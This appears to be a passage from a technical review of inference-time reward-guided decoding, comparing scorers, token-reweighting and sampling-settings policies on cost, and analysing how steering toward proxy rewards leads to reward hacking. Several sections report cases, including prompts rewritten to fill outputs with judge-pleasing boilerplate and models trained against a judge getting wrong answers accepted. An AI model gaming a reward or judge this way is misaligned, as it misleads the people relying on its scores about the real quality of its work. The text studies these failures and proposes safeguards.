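*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaRMA, a scorer of the second kind. It learns from human preferences between existing responses, so it needs no rollouts. Training alternates between two losses. The first trains the scorer to rate the preferred response in each pair above the other. The second moves a prefix's score toward the highest score among its one-token continuations. Computing this second loss would be far too slow with a scorer that needed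 a separate call for every token in the vocabulary.

FaRMA therefore values a prefix by the best ending it could lead to. Q♯'s exponential average approaches the same value as steering gets stronger. When steering is weak, the best ending is a poor guide because the model may well write a bad one.

The FaRMA experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for Reddit summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue. The times are for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses, and a separate reward model scored the results. CARDS samples text in segments and rejects those with low rewards.

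| Method | Scorer calls per summary | Reward, summaries | Minutes, summaries | Reward, dialogue | Minutes, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 603 | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| PARGS | 584 | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 33 | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0 | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

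FaRMA was nearly six times as fast as Controlled Decoding on summaries and earned a clearly higher reward. The standard errors were between 0.12 and 0.22, so its lead over PARGS on dialogue could be due to chance. Its dialogue responses were longer than Controlled Decoding's (90 tokens against 63), which would raise its reward if the reward model favours length. A FaRMA scorer half the size of the base model cut the dialogue time to 3 minutes but lowered the reward to 1.41.

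Taking more time could still yield a higher reward. With a stricter threshold for accepting segments, CARDS reached a reward of 2.60 on summaries but took 78 minutes. Fine-tuning matched FaRMA's reward with no slowdown.

Some of FaRMA's speed advantage comes from how Rashid and colleagues implemented the other methods. Controlled Decoding doesn't need 603 separate calls. Zhou and colleagues put the 20 most likely tokens into one call and masked them from one another, so that each candidate could attend only to the prefix and itself. They also found that a scorer of candidates was more accurate on validation problems than one that covers the whole vocabulary (82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K, and 67.4% against 66.4% on MATH). The higher rewards in FaRMA's test therefore probably come from its training rather than from scoring the whole vocabulary.

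### Training a scorer compared with fine-tuning

The training times Rashid and colleagues report don't clearly support their claim that reward models take less compute to train than models fine-tuned with PPO or DPO. For summaries, FaRMA took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 4.7 GPU-hours. DPO took 2.5 hours on one A40, helped by LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. PPO took 1.8 hours on one A100, a faster GPU, and used 10,000 rollouts.

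Unlike FaRMA, PPO also needs a reward model before it can start. Training the ordinary reward model for ARGS took 6 GPU-hours on A40s. If a model like that had to be trained for PPO, FaRMA would probably use less compute overall, but a developer who already had one would save little or no compute by training a scorer.

### Packing candidates and skipping steps

A scorer's parameter count can be a poor guide to how much it slows generation. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Using the scorer at every step made generation take 4.55 times as long, even though they scored all the candidates in one call. Each call took 32 to 34 milliseconds whether there were two candidates or five, so most of that time was probably the fixed overhead of calling a second model.

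Skipping the scorer at steps where the base model was confident helped much more. Zhang and colleagues called the scorer only when the entropy of the next-token distribution was at least 0.5, which happened at 19.5% of steps. Generation then took 1.90 times as long as without steering.

Even a scorer that shortens responses may not save time. On MATH-500, strong steering reduced the average length from 637 tokens with greedy decoding to 392, while accuracy fell from 55.8% to 50.7%. If each token takes 1.9 times as long, the shorter answers take about 17% longer to generate than the greedy ones.

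The scorer compared well with reinforcement learning in accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model steered by the scorer toward shorter answers scored 54.2% with an average of 5,611 tokens. The same model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with a length penalty scored 51.3% with an average of 5,599. The difference is small for a contest with 30 problems, and the fine-tuned model had no scorer to slow it down.

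### Blocks, second models and small networks

Blockwise sampling calls the scorer less often but requires the base model to generate more tokens. For a 96-token response with six candidates per 32-token block, the scorer runs 18 times, compared with 960 if it rated ten candidates separately at every token. The base model generates about six times as many tokens as the decoder keeps, as in best-of-6, but blockwise sampling can replace a much larger best-of-*K*, as it did in the length experiment of Mudgal and colleagues. Readers also wait less because the decoder can show each block once it is chosen, while best-of-*K* must finish every response first.

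A token-reweighting policy runs a second language model once per token. A scorer that covers the whole vocabulary does the same, so the two should run at similar speeds if they are the same size.

A settings network adds far less computation. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the overhead of theirs negligible but give no timing. Wang and colleagues report that AutoDeco's two small networks typically add 1–2% to generation time. The temperature network runs alongside the base model's final layer, and the top-p network then uses the temperature as one of its inputs.

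The next table compares inference overhead. The ratios come from different models and machines. Rashid and colleagues reported times in whole minutes, so their ratios are approximate.

| Steering component | Extra work | Effect on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer, separate call for each candidate | Ten scorer calls per token | About 14 times as long |
| Scorer, candidates packed together | One scorer call per token | 4.55 times as long, or 1.90 with skipping |
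| Scorer for the whole vocabulary | One scorer call per token | About 2.5 times as long |
| Blockwise sampling | *K* continuations per block, each rated once | About *K* times the base model's work |
| Token-reweighting policy | One adapter call per token | Similar to a whole-vocabulary scorer of the same size |
| Settings network | One or two very small networks per token | 1–2% longer |

The extra compute needed to generate responses can soon outweigh any training compute saved by stored supervision. In the five-reward budget, the CD-FUDGE scorer took 15 fewer GPU-hours to train than the settings policies. If it runs as fast as FaRMA, it adds 1.5 seconds to a response that the base model generates in 1 second, while a settings network adds at most 0.02 seconds. At that rate, the scorer uses up the 15 GPU-hours it saved after about 36,000 responses, which is no more than the number used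 to train it. The scorer would keep its saving of 65 GPU-hours over token-reweighting policies of the same size, because they run at about the same speed.

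## Whether reward proxies mislead the steering

Bhardwaj and colleagues' last claim is that their policy does not rely on "reward proxies". Training on final rewards removes the need for a scorer that could mispredict them, but the policy still learns to follow the reward where the reward differs from what people want.

### A perfect scorer for a faulty reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an invented case small enough to compute exactly. A base model can give five responses, and two proxies estimate their true reward.

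| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| *b* | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *c* | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| *d* | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| *e* | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly accurate on the common responses but overrates two rare ones. Proxy B overrates the most common response, which is also the worst. Suppose a scorer predicts the proxy perfectly, and the decoder multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy}}$.

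| Steering strength | Average proxy A | True reward, steering by A | Average proxy B | True reward, steering by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Steering by proxy A helps up to a strength of about 6 and then does harm, while steering by proxy B does harm from the start. The scorer makes no mistakes in either case. A token-reweighting policy that learned perfectly from the same rewards, with no KL penalty, would match the last row, always writing *e* under proxy A and *a* under proxy B.

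A reward can also seem accurate on the base model's text and still score the worst response highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Their base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common responses correctly, so a check on ordinary samples would rarely reveal a problem. But a policy that maximizes this reward alone will always write the third response.

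A KL penalty makes a large difference here because the third response leads by only 0.02. At a steering strength of 20, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86. The worst response would become as likely as the best only at a strength of about 160.

### A hand-made reward for summaries

The reward used by Bhardwaj and colleagues is a proxy for summary quality. ROUGE-L carries half the weight. A length term, weighted 0.2, penalizes summaries longer or shorter than a target based on the source, and a coverage bonus, weighted 0.1, rewards using source words of more than four characters. The reward also falls if more than 30% of the words are repeats, and by 0.05 if the summary lacks sentence-ending punctuation.

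None of these terms measures whether the summary is true. If the reference is "The drug did not reduce pain", the summary "The drug did reduce pain" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.91, although it means the opposite. "Patients on the drug felt no relief" has the right meaning but scores only 0.31.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can adapt to objectives that "hand-crafted scoring functions" may not easily capture, but their own reward is such a function. They acknowledge that the result depends on how well the reward captures the intended qualities. They tested six versions of the reward with Granite on arXiv papers. The last column of the table shows the policy's gain over greedy decoding divided by the gain from a fixed temperature of 0.3.

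| Reward | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Learned policy | Policy's gain ÷ fixed temperature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.9 |
| ROUGE-L, length and repetition | 0.335 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 1.7 |
| Full reward without coverage | 0.219 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 2.3 |
| Full reward, softer repetition penalty | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 2.3 |
| Full reward, sigmoid scaling | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.382 | 3.8 |
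| Full reward | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | 2.4 |

With word overlap alone as the reward, the policy did no better than the fixed temperature. Each row uses a different scale, so the other rows don't show that a richer reward produced better summaries. The difference in scale is clearest for greedy decoding, which always writes the same summary of a given article but has average scores ranging from 0.158 to 0.431 across the rows.

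Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compare percentage gains within each row, but these still depend on where the scale puts zero. Adding 0.2 to every score in the last row would cut the policy's gain over greedy decoding from 60% to 32% without changing any summary. The ratio in the last column avoids this problem if the scales differ only by an added constant and a multiplying factor, which is not the case for sigmoid scaling. Judged by this ratio, softening the repetition penalty seems to have made almost no difference, whereas the percentage gains of 17% and 60% make the difference look large. The ratios are rough because they are computed from small differences with no error bars.

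Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the ablation to show that changing the reward changes what the policy learns, so they scored each policy with the reward it was trained on. They used no human ratings or separate judge. The published totals therefore don't show whether the policy scored higher by writing better summaries or just by getting closer to the target length and ending more often with a full stop.

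### What direct training removes

The best argument for training on final rewards is that prefix scorers sometimes fail badly. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the AutoDeco group) trained a Controlled Decoding scorer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The average reward fell as they increased the steering strength. With a second reward model, the best improvement was only 0.06, and doubling the training data did not help.

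ARGS, which applies a reward model for finished text directly to prefixes, raised the average reward of the same Llama model from −0.24 to 1.87, so the reward model did not cause Controlled Decoding's failure. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the learned prefix scorer could not generalize from the training prompts to the test prompts. Controlled Decoding has worked with other Llama 3 scorers, as in the mathematics tests of Zhou, Wang and colleagues, so this failure doesn't rule out the method. But a policy trained on the reward model's scores would not have depended on this scorer.

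Choosing the highest-rated candidate makes prediction errors more harmful. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this problem for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Suppose only one candidate step can still lead to the right answer, and the scorer rates it higher than the others on average, by twice the standard deviation of its random errors. With one bad candidate, the decoder picks the wrong step 8% of the time. With seven, it does so 29% of the time, because any of them could be overrated by chance. The decoder faces this risk at every step of the solution.

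Their remedy is to keep several promising prefixes that differ from one another, since similar prefixes are likely to share the same scoring error. This improved ordinary guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. It requires no new training, but it addresses only the scorer's errors and does not fix a flawed reward.

Rewarding correct answers, as Su and colleagues do, can bring the reward closer to the user's goal. The two differ little if the user wants only the correct answer. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when only the answer is checked, a lucky guess or invented reasoning can receive full reward. That matters to a student who wants to learn from the solution.

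This advantage comes from the reward, and a prefix scorer can learn from the same checks, as Q♯ does. The policy's own advantage is that it has no prediction error during generation, but this helps only where the reward is right. In the five-response example, a scorer for proxy A that mistakenly gave *e* a low value would steer better than one that predicted proxy A perfectly.

### Longer responses

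Steering toward a learned reward often makes responses longer, as Mudgal and colleagues found with helpfulness and harmlessness. This is probably because people often prefer fuller answers, so a reward model trained on their choices scores longer answers higher.

Correcting for length with a second scorer lowered the win rate, so part of the apparent improvement had depended on the extra length. That part may have been real, since some questions need a longer answer, but the model that judged the responses may also have rated longer ones higher regardless of quality. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The same correction to a policy would have required a new training run with length in the reward.

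Rewarding length directly can lead a model to pad its answers. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model trained to explain charts, with a reward for longer reasoning, sometimes added line breaks or repeated characters. To make the pressure more gradual, the training gave half the reward at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold. It also gave no reward for more than five line breaks in a row. Because the model was fine-tuned, it could learn to produce padding that it would rarely have written before. The summarization reward of Bhardwaj and colleagues is less vulnerable to padding, because its length term also penalizes summaries that are too long.

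### Higher rewards and worse responses

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even a nearly perfectly trained reward model's scores are at best correlated with how well a model performs. Reward hacking occurs when steering raises the reward by exploiting the gap between the two. Wang, Lin and colleagues demonstrated reward hacking in a frozen Qwen3-8B. They ran ARGS on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, at steering strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the responses at each strength with the base model's.

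Wang, Lin and colleagues saw no reward hacking at a steering strength of 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward increased, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. They distinguish this from over-steering, in which strong steering produces such poor text that the reward falls too.

The rewards of ARGS's finished responses rose, when they should have fallen if ARGS had merely mispredicted how its prefixes would end. The steering therefore succeeded by the reward model's measure, but the reward model gave high scores to the wrong responses. GPT-4's ratings are also only a proxy for what people want, but they were not used in the steering.

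Wang, Lin and colleagues capped the reward score at each token, at either 5 or 2. Both caps lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap of 2, there was no reward hacking at any strength tested.

A cap on the reward limits how unlikely a token the reward can promote. ARGS adds $\lambda$ times the reward to each token's log-probability. If the scores lie between 0 and a cap $B$, the reward can overcome a difference in log-probability of at most $\lambda B$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $B = 2$, the chosen token can be at most $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than the base model's most likely token. With $B = 5$, it can be about 22,000 times less likely. When the decoder samples instead of picking the top score, the same bounds on the scores keep the KL divergence at each token below $\lambda B$.

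The disadvantage is that a cap removes the difference between good and excellent responses. On prompts from Reddit, Controlled Decoding raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, and a plain cap brought it back down to 2.96. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore propose a reward that rises steeply around a threshold and then levels off:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r(x,y)-m(x))\big).$$

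Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\alpha$ sets the steepness, and $m(x)$ is a threshold for the prompt, estimated from ten of the base model's responses. The score never exceeds $B$, and most of its range distinguishes better responses from worse ones near the threshold. Controlled Decoding trained on this reward reached 3.37. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as those of ordinary Controlled Decoding in 64% of comparisons, and in 69% on the helpfulness prompts. Because ties count as successes, 50% would not mean that the two methods were equal.

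The method still treats the reward model's score as a measure of what the user wants, but reward models often rank the same responses differently. Wang, Lin and colleagues used two public reward models to rank ten Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts. The two models ordered 40% of response pairs differently and ranked the same response first for only 20% of prompts, compared with 10% by chance. A second pairing agreed more, ordering 31% of pairs differently and ranking the same response first for 36% of prompts. A decoder that finds the response one reward model scores highest will therefore often find one that another reward model would not rank first.

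### When to stop optimizing

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a theory of when stronger selection begins to do harm. It applies most directly to best-of-*n*, another name for best-of-*K*. They replace each response's proxy reward by its percentile $u$ among the base model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at that percentile, the average true reward is

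$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near the top percentile. Khalaf and colleagues prove that $f$ has at most one turning point, so the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded and nonnegative, and that stronger selection shifts probability toward higher proxy rewards in a regular way, as best-of-*n* does.

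The theorem guarantees a simple curve, which makes the best stopping point easier to find. It does not mean that reward hacking always happens, although the paper describes it as inevitable. More selection never hurts if the proxy ranks every response correctly.

A small error in the proxy can still greatly reduce the true reward. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy percentile for most responses but is zero for the top 5%. The average true reward with $n$ samples is then $f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$, which gives 0.45 with one sample, 0.62 with four, 0.52 with ten and 0.07 with fifty. Four samples are best, and with fifty the decoder nearly always picks a response that the proxy overrates.

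Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, estimates the slope of this curve and finds where it reaches zero. It can tune three methods:

- Best-of-*n*, where it chooses the number of samples.
- Soft best-of-*n*, which picks among *n* samples at random, with weights $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy}}$. Here it chooses $\lambda$, and the best value is the point where the proxy and true rewards of the selected responses are no longer correlated.
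- Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. Here it chooses the average number.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for a set of sample responses, which could come from people or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every response. In one experiment, a large reward model supplied the true rewards, and much smaller proxy models were trained to reproduce its preferences. The proxies' scores then determined which of up to 12,600 responses to select for each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in true reward when reward hacking appeared, but when a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to skip selection.

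The experiments cover only methods that choose among complete responses. In theory, the true reward also has a single turning point under the ideal steered distribution over whole responses, which Q♯ would produce if its scorer made no errors. Controlled Decoding aims at a different distribution, and the theorem does not rule out that, with its learned scorers, the true reward rises and falls several times as the steering strength increases.

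*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a best-of-*N* system that discards responses a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring of the rest. Its results explicitly exclude step-by-step decoding. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. The system returns one of these unsafe responses at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average. Staying close to the base model's distribution limits how much selection amplifies the filter's mistakes, but doesn't remove those mistakes.

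### Reward hacking by learned decoding policies

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a reinforcement-learned decoding policy exploits a learned reward while the base model stays frozen. Bhardwaj and colleagues could easily have missed such exploitation in their experiments with policies that choose sampling settings, because they measured success only with the training reward.

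The closest example may be the module from Kim, Chang and colleagues that learned to predict the length of intensive-care stays, probably by choosing the most common answer most of the time. The reward was verifiable because each answer was either right or wrong, but it gave no extra credit for recognizing the rarer cases, which a hospital would presumably care about.

Optimizing the prompt of a fixed model can also produce reward hacking. Wahi reports that an automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions for a model that looked for software defects. The share of the model's explanations that a judge model accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model identified defects no more precisely. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the new prompt made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of terms that the judge tended to reward. The optimizer changed text rather than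 token probabilities, but the case shows that freezing a model's weights does not protect against a faulty reward.

*The Path Matters* (2026) describes one safeguard against a misleading reward proxy. Its policy decides when to commit to each token in a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A learned reward model scores the finished answer, and a separate penalty prevents invalid code from getting a high score by accident.

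More evidence comes from models whose weights do change. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed judge got it to accept more of their answers without solving more problems. A token-reweighting policy could probably learn to do the same, since it can make almost any response more likely. A policy that sets only the temperature would be less able to produce persuasive wrong answers that the base model rarely writes.

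### Limiting the harm

The three kinds of component differ in how easily a developer can restrain them.

| Safeguard | Prefix scorer | Token-reweighting policy | Sampling-settings policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker steering after training | Lower $\lambda$ | Lower the weight on its log-probabilities | Narrow the range of settings |
| KL penalty | Built into the tokenwise sampling rule | Optional during training | Optional during training |
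| Capped reward | Cap the stored scores and retrain, or cap the predictions | Retrain on new rollouts | Retrain on new rollouts |
| Limited actions | Optional, by scoring only likely tokens | Optional, by excluding unlikely tokens | Built in |

Restricting a policy's actions protects against some proxy faults but not others. In the five-response example, suppose each response is a single token and the sampler has the same range of settings as the policy of Bhardwaj and colleagues. Under proxy A, the highest-scoring settings are a temperature of 1.2 and no top-p cutoff, which give an average true reward of 0.33, slightly above the base model's 0.31. The sampler cannot make the overrated rare responses common. Under proxy B, the highest-scoring settings are a low temperature and a top-p of 0.8, so the sampler always writes *a* and the true reward falls to zero. Wahi found the same pattern with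 a different restricted family, whose true reward was 0.60 under proxy A and 0.04 under proxy B.

A KL penalty gives a more general guarantee, though a weak one. If the proxy's errors span a range of $M$, steering can increase its average overestimate by at most

$$M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the increase is at most a tenth of $M$. At 2 nats or more, the formula allows an increase of $M$, which is the largest possible. The limit of 10 that Mudgal and colleagues used is therefore a rule of thumb with no guarantee.

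Caps work better with a KL penalty. If proxy A is capped at 0.8, then *c*, *d* and *e* all receive the same reward. Strong steering with a KL penalty keeps them in the base model's proportions, so *c* is the most common and the true reward approaches 0.79, which is higher than at any steering strength without the cap. A policy that only maximizes the capped reward can produce *c*, *d* and *e* in any proportions, so its true reward could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. The same cap helps much less with proxy B, where strong steering still lowers the true reward to 0.22.

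All of these safeguards have settings that a developer cannot choose using the training reward, because the strongest steering will usually score highest on it. Choosing them requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or a judge not used in training. With a prefix scorer, the developer can generate responses at ten steering strengths, have them rated and keep the best strength, without retraining. The same works for a token-reweighting policy if the developer varies the weight on its log-probabilities. For a sampling-settings policy, the developer can narrow the range of settings after training, but this is a cruder adjustment.
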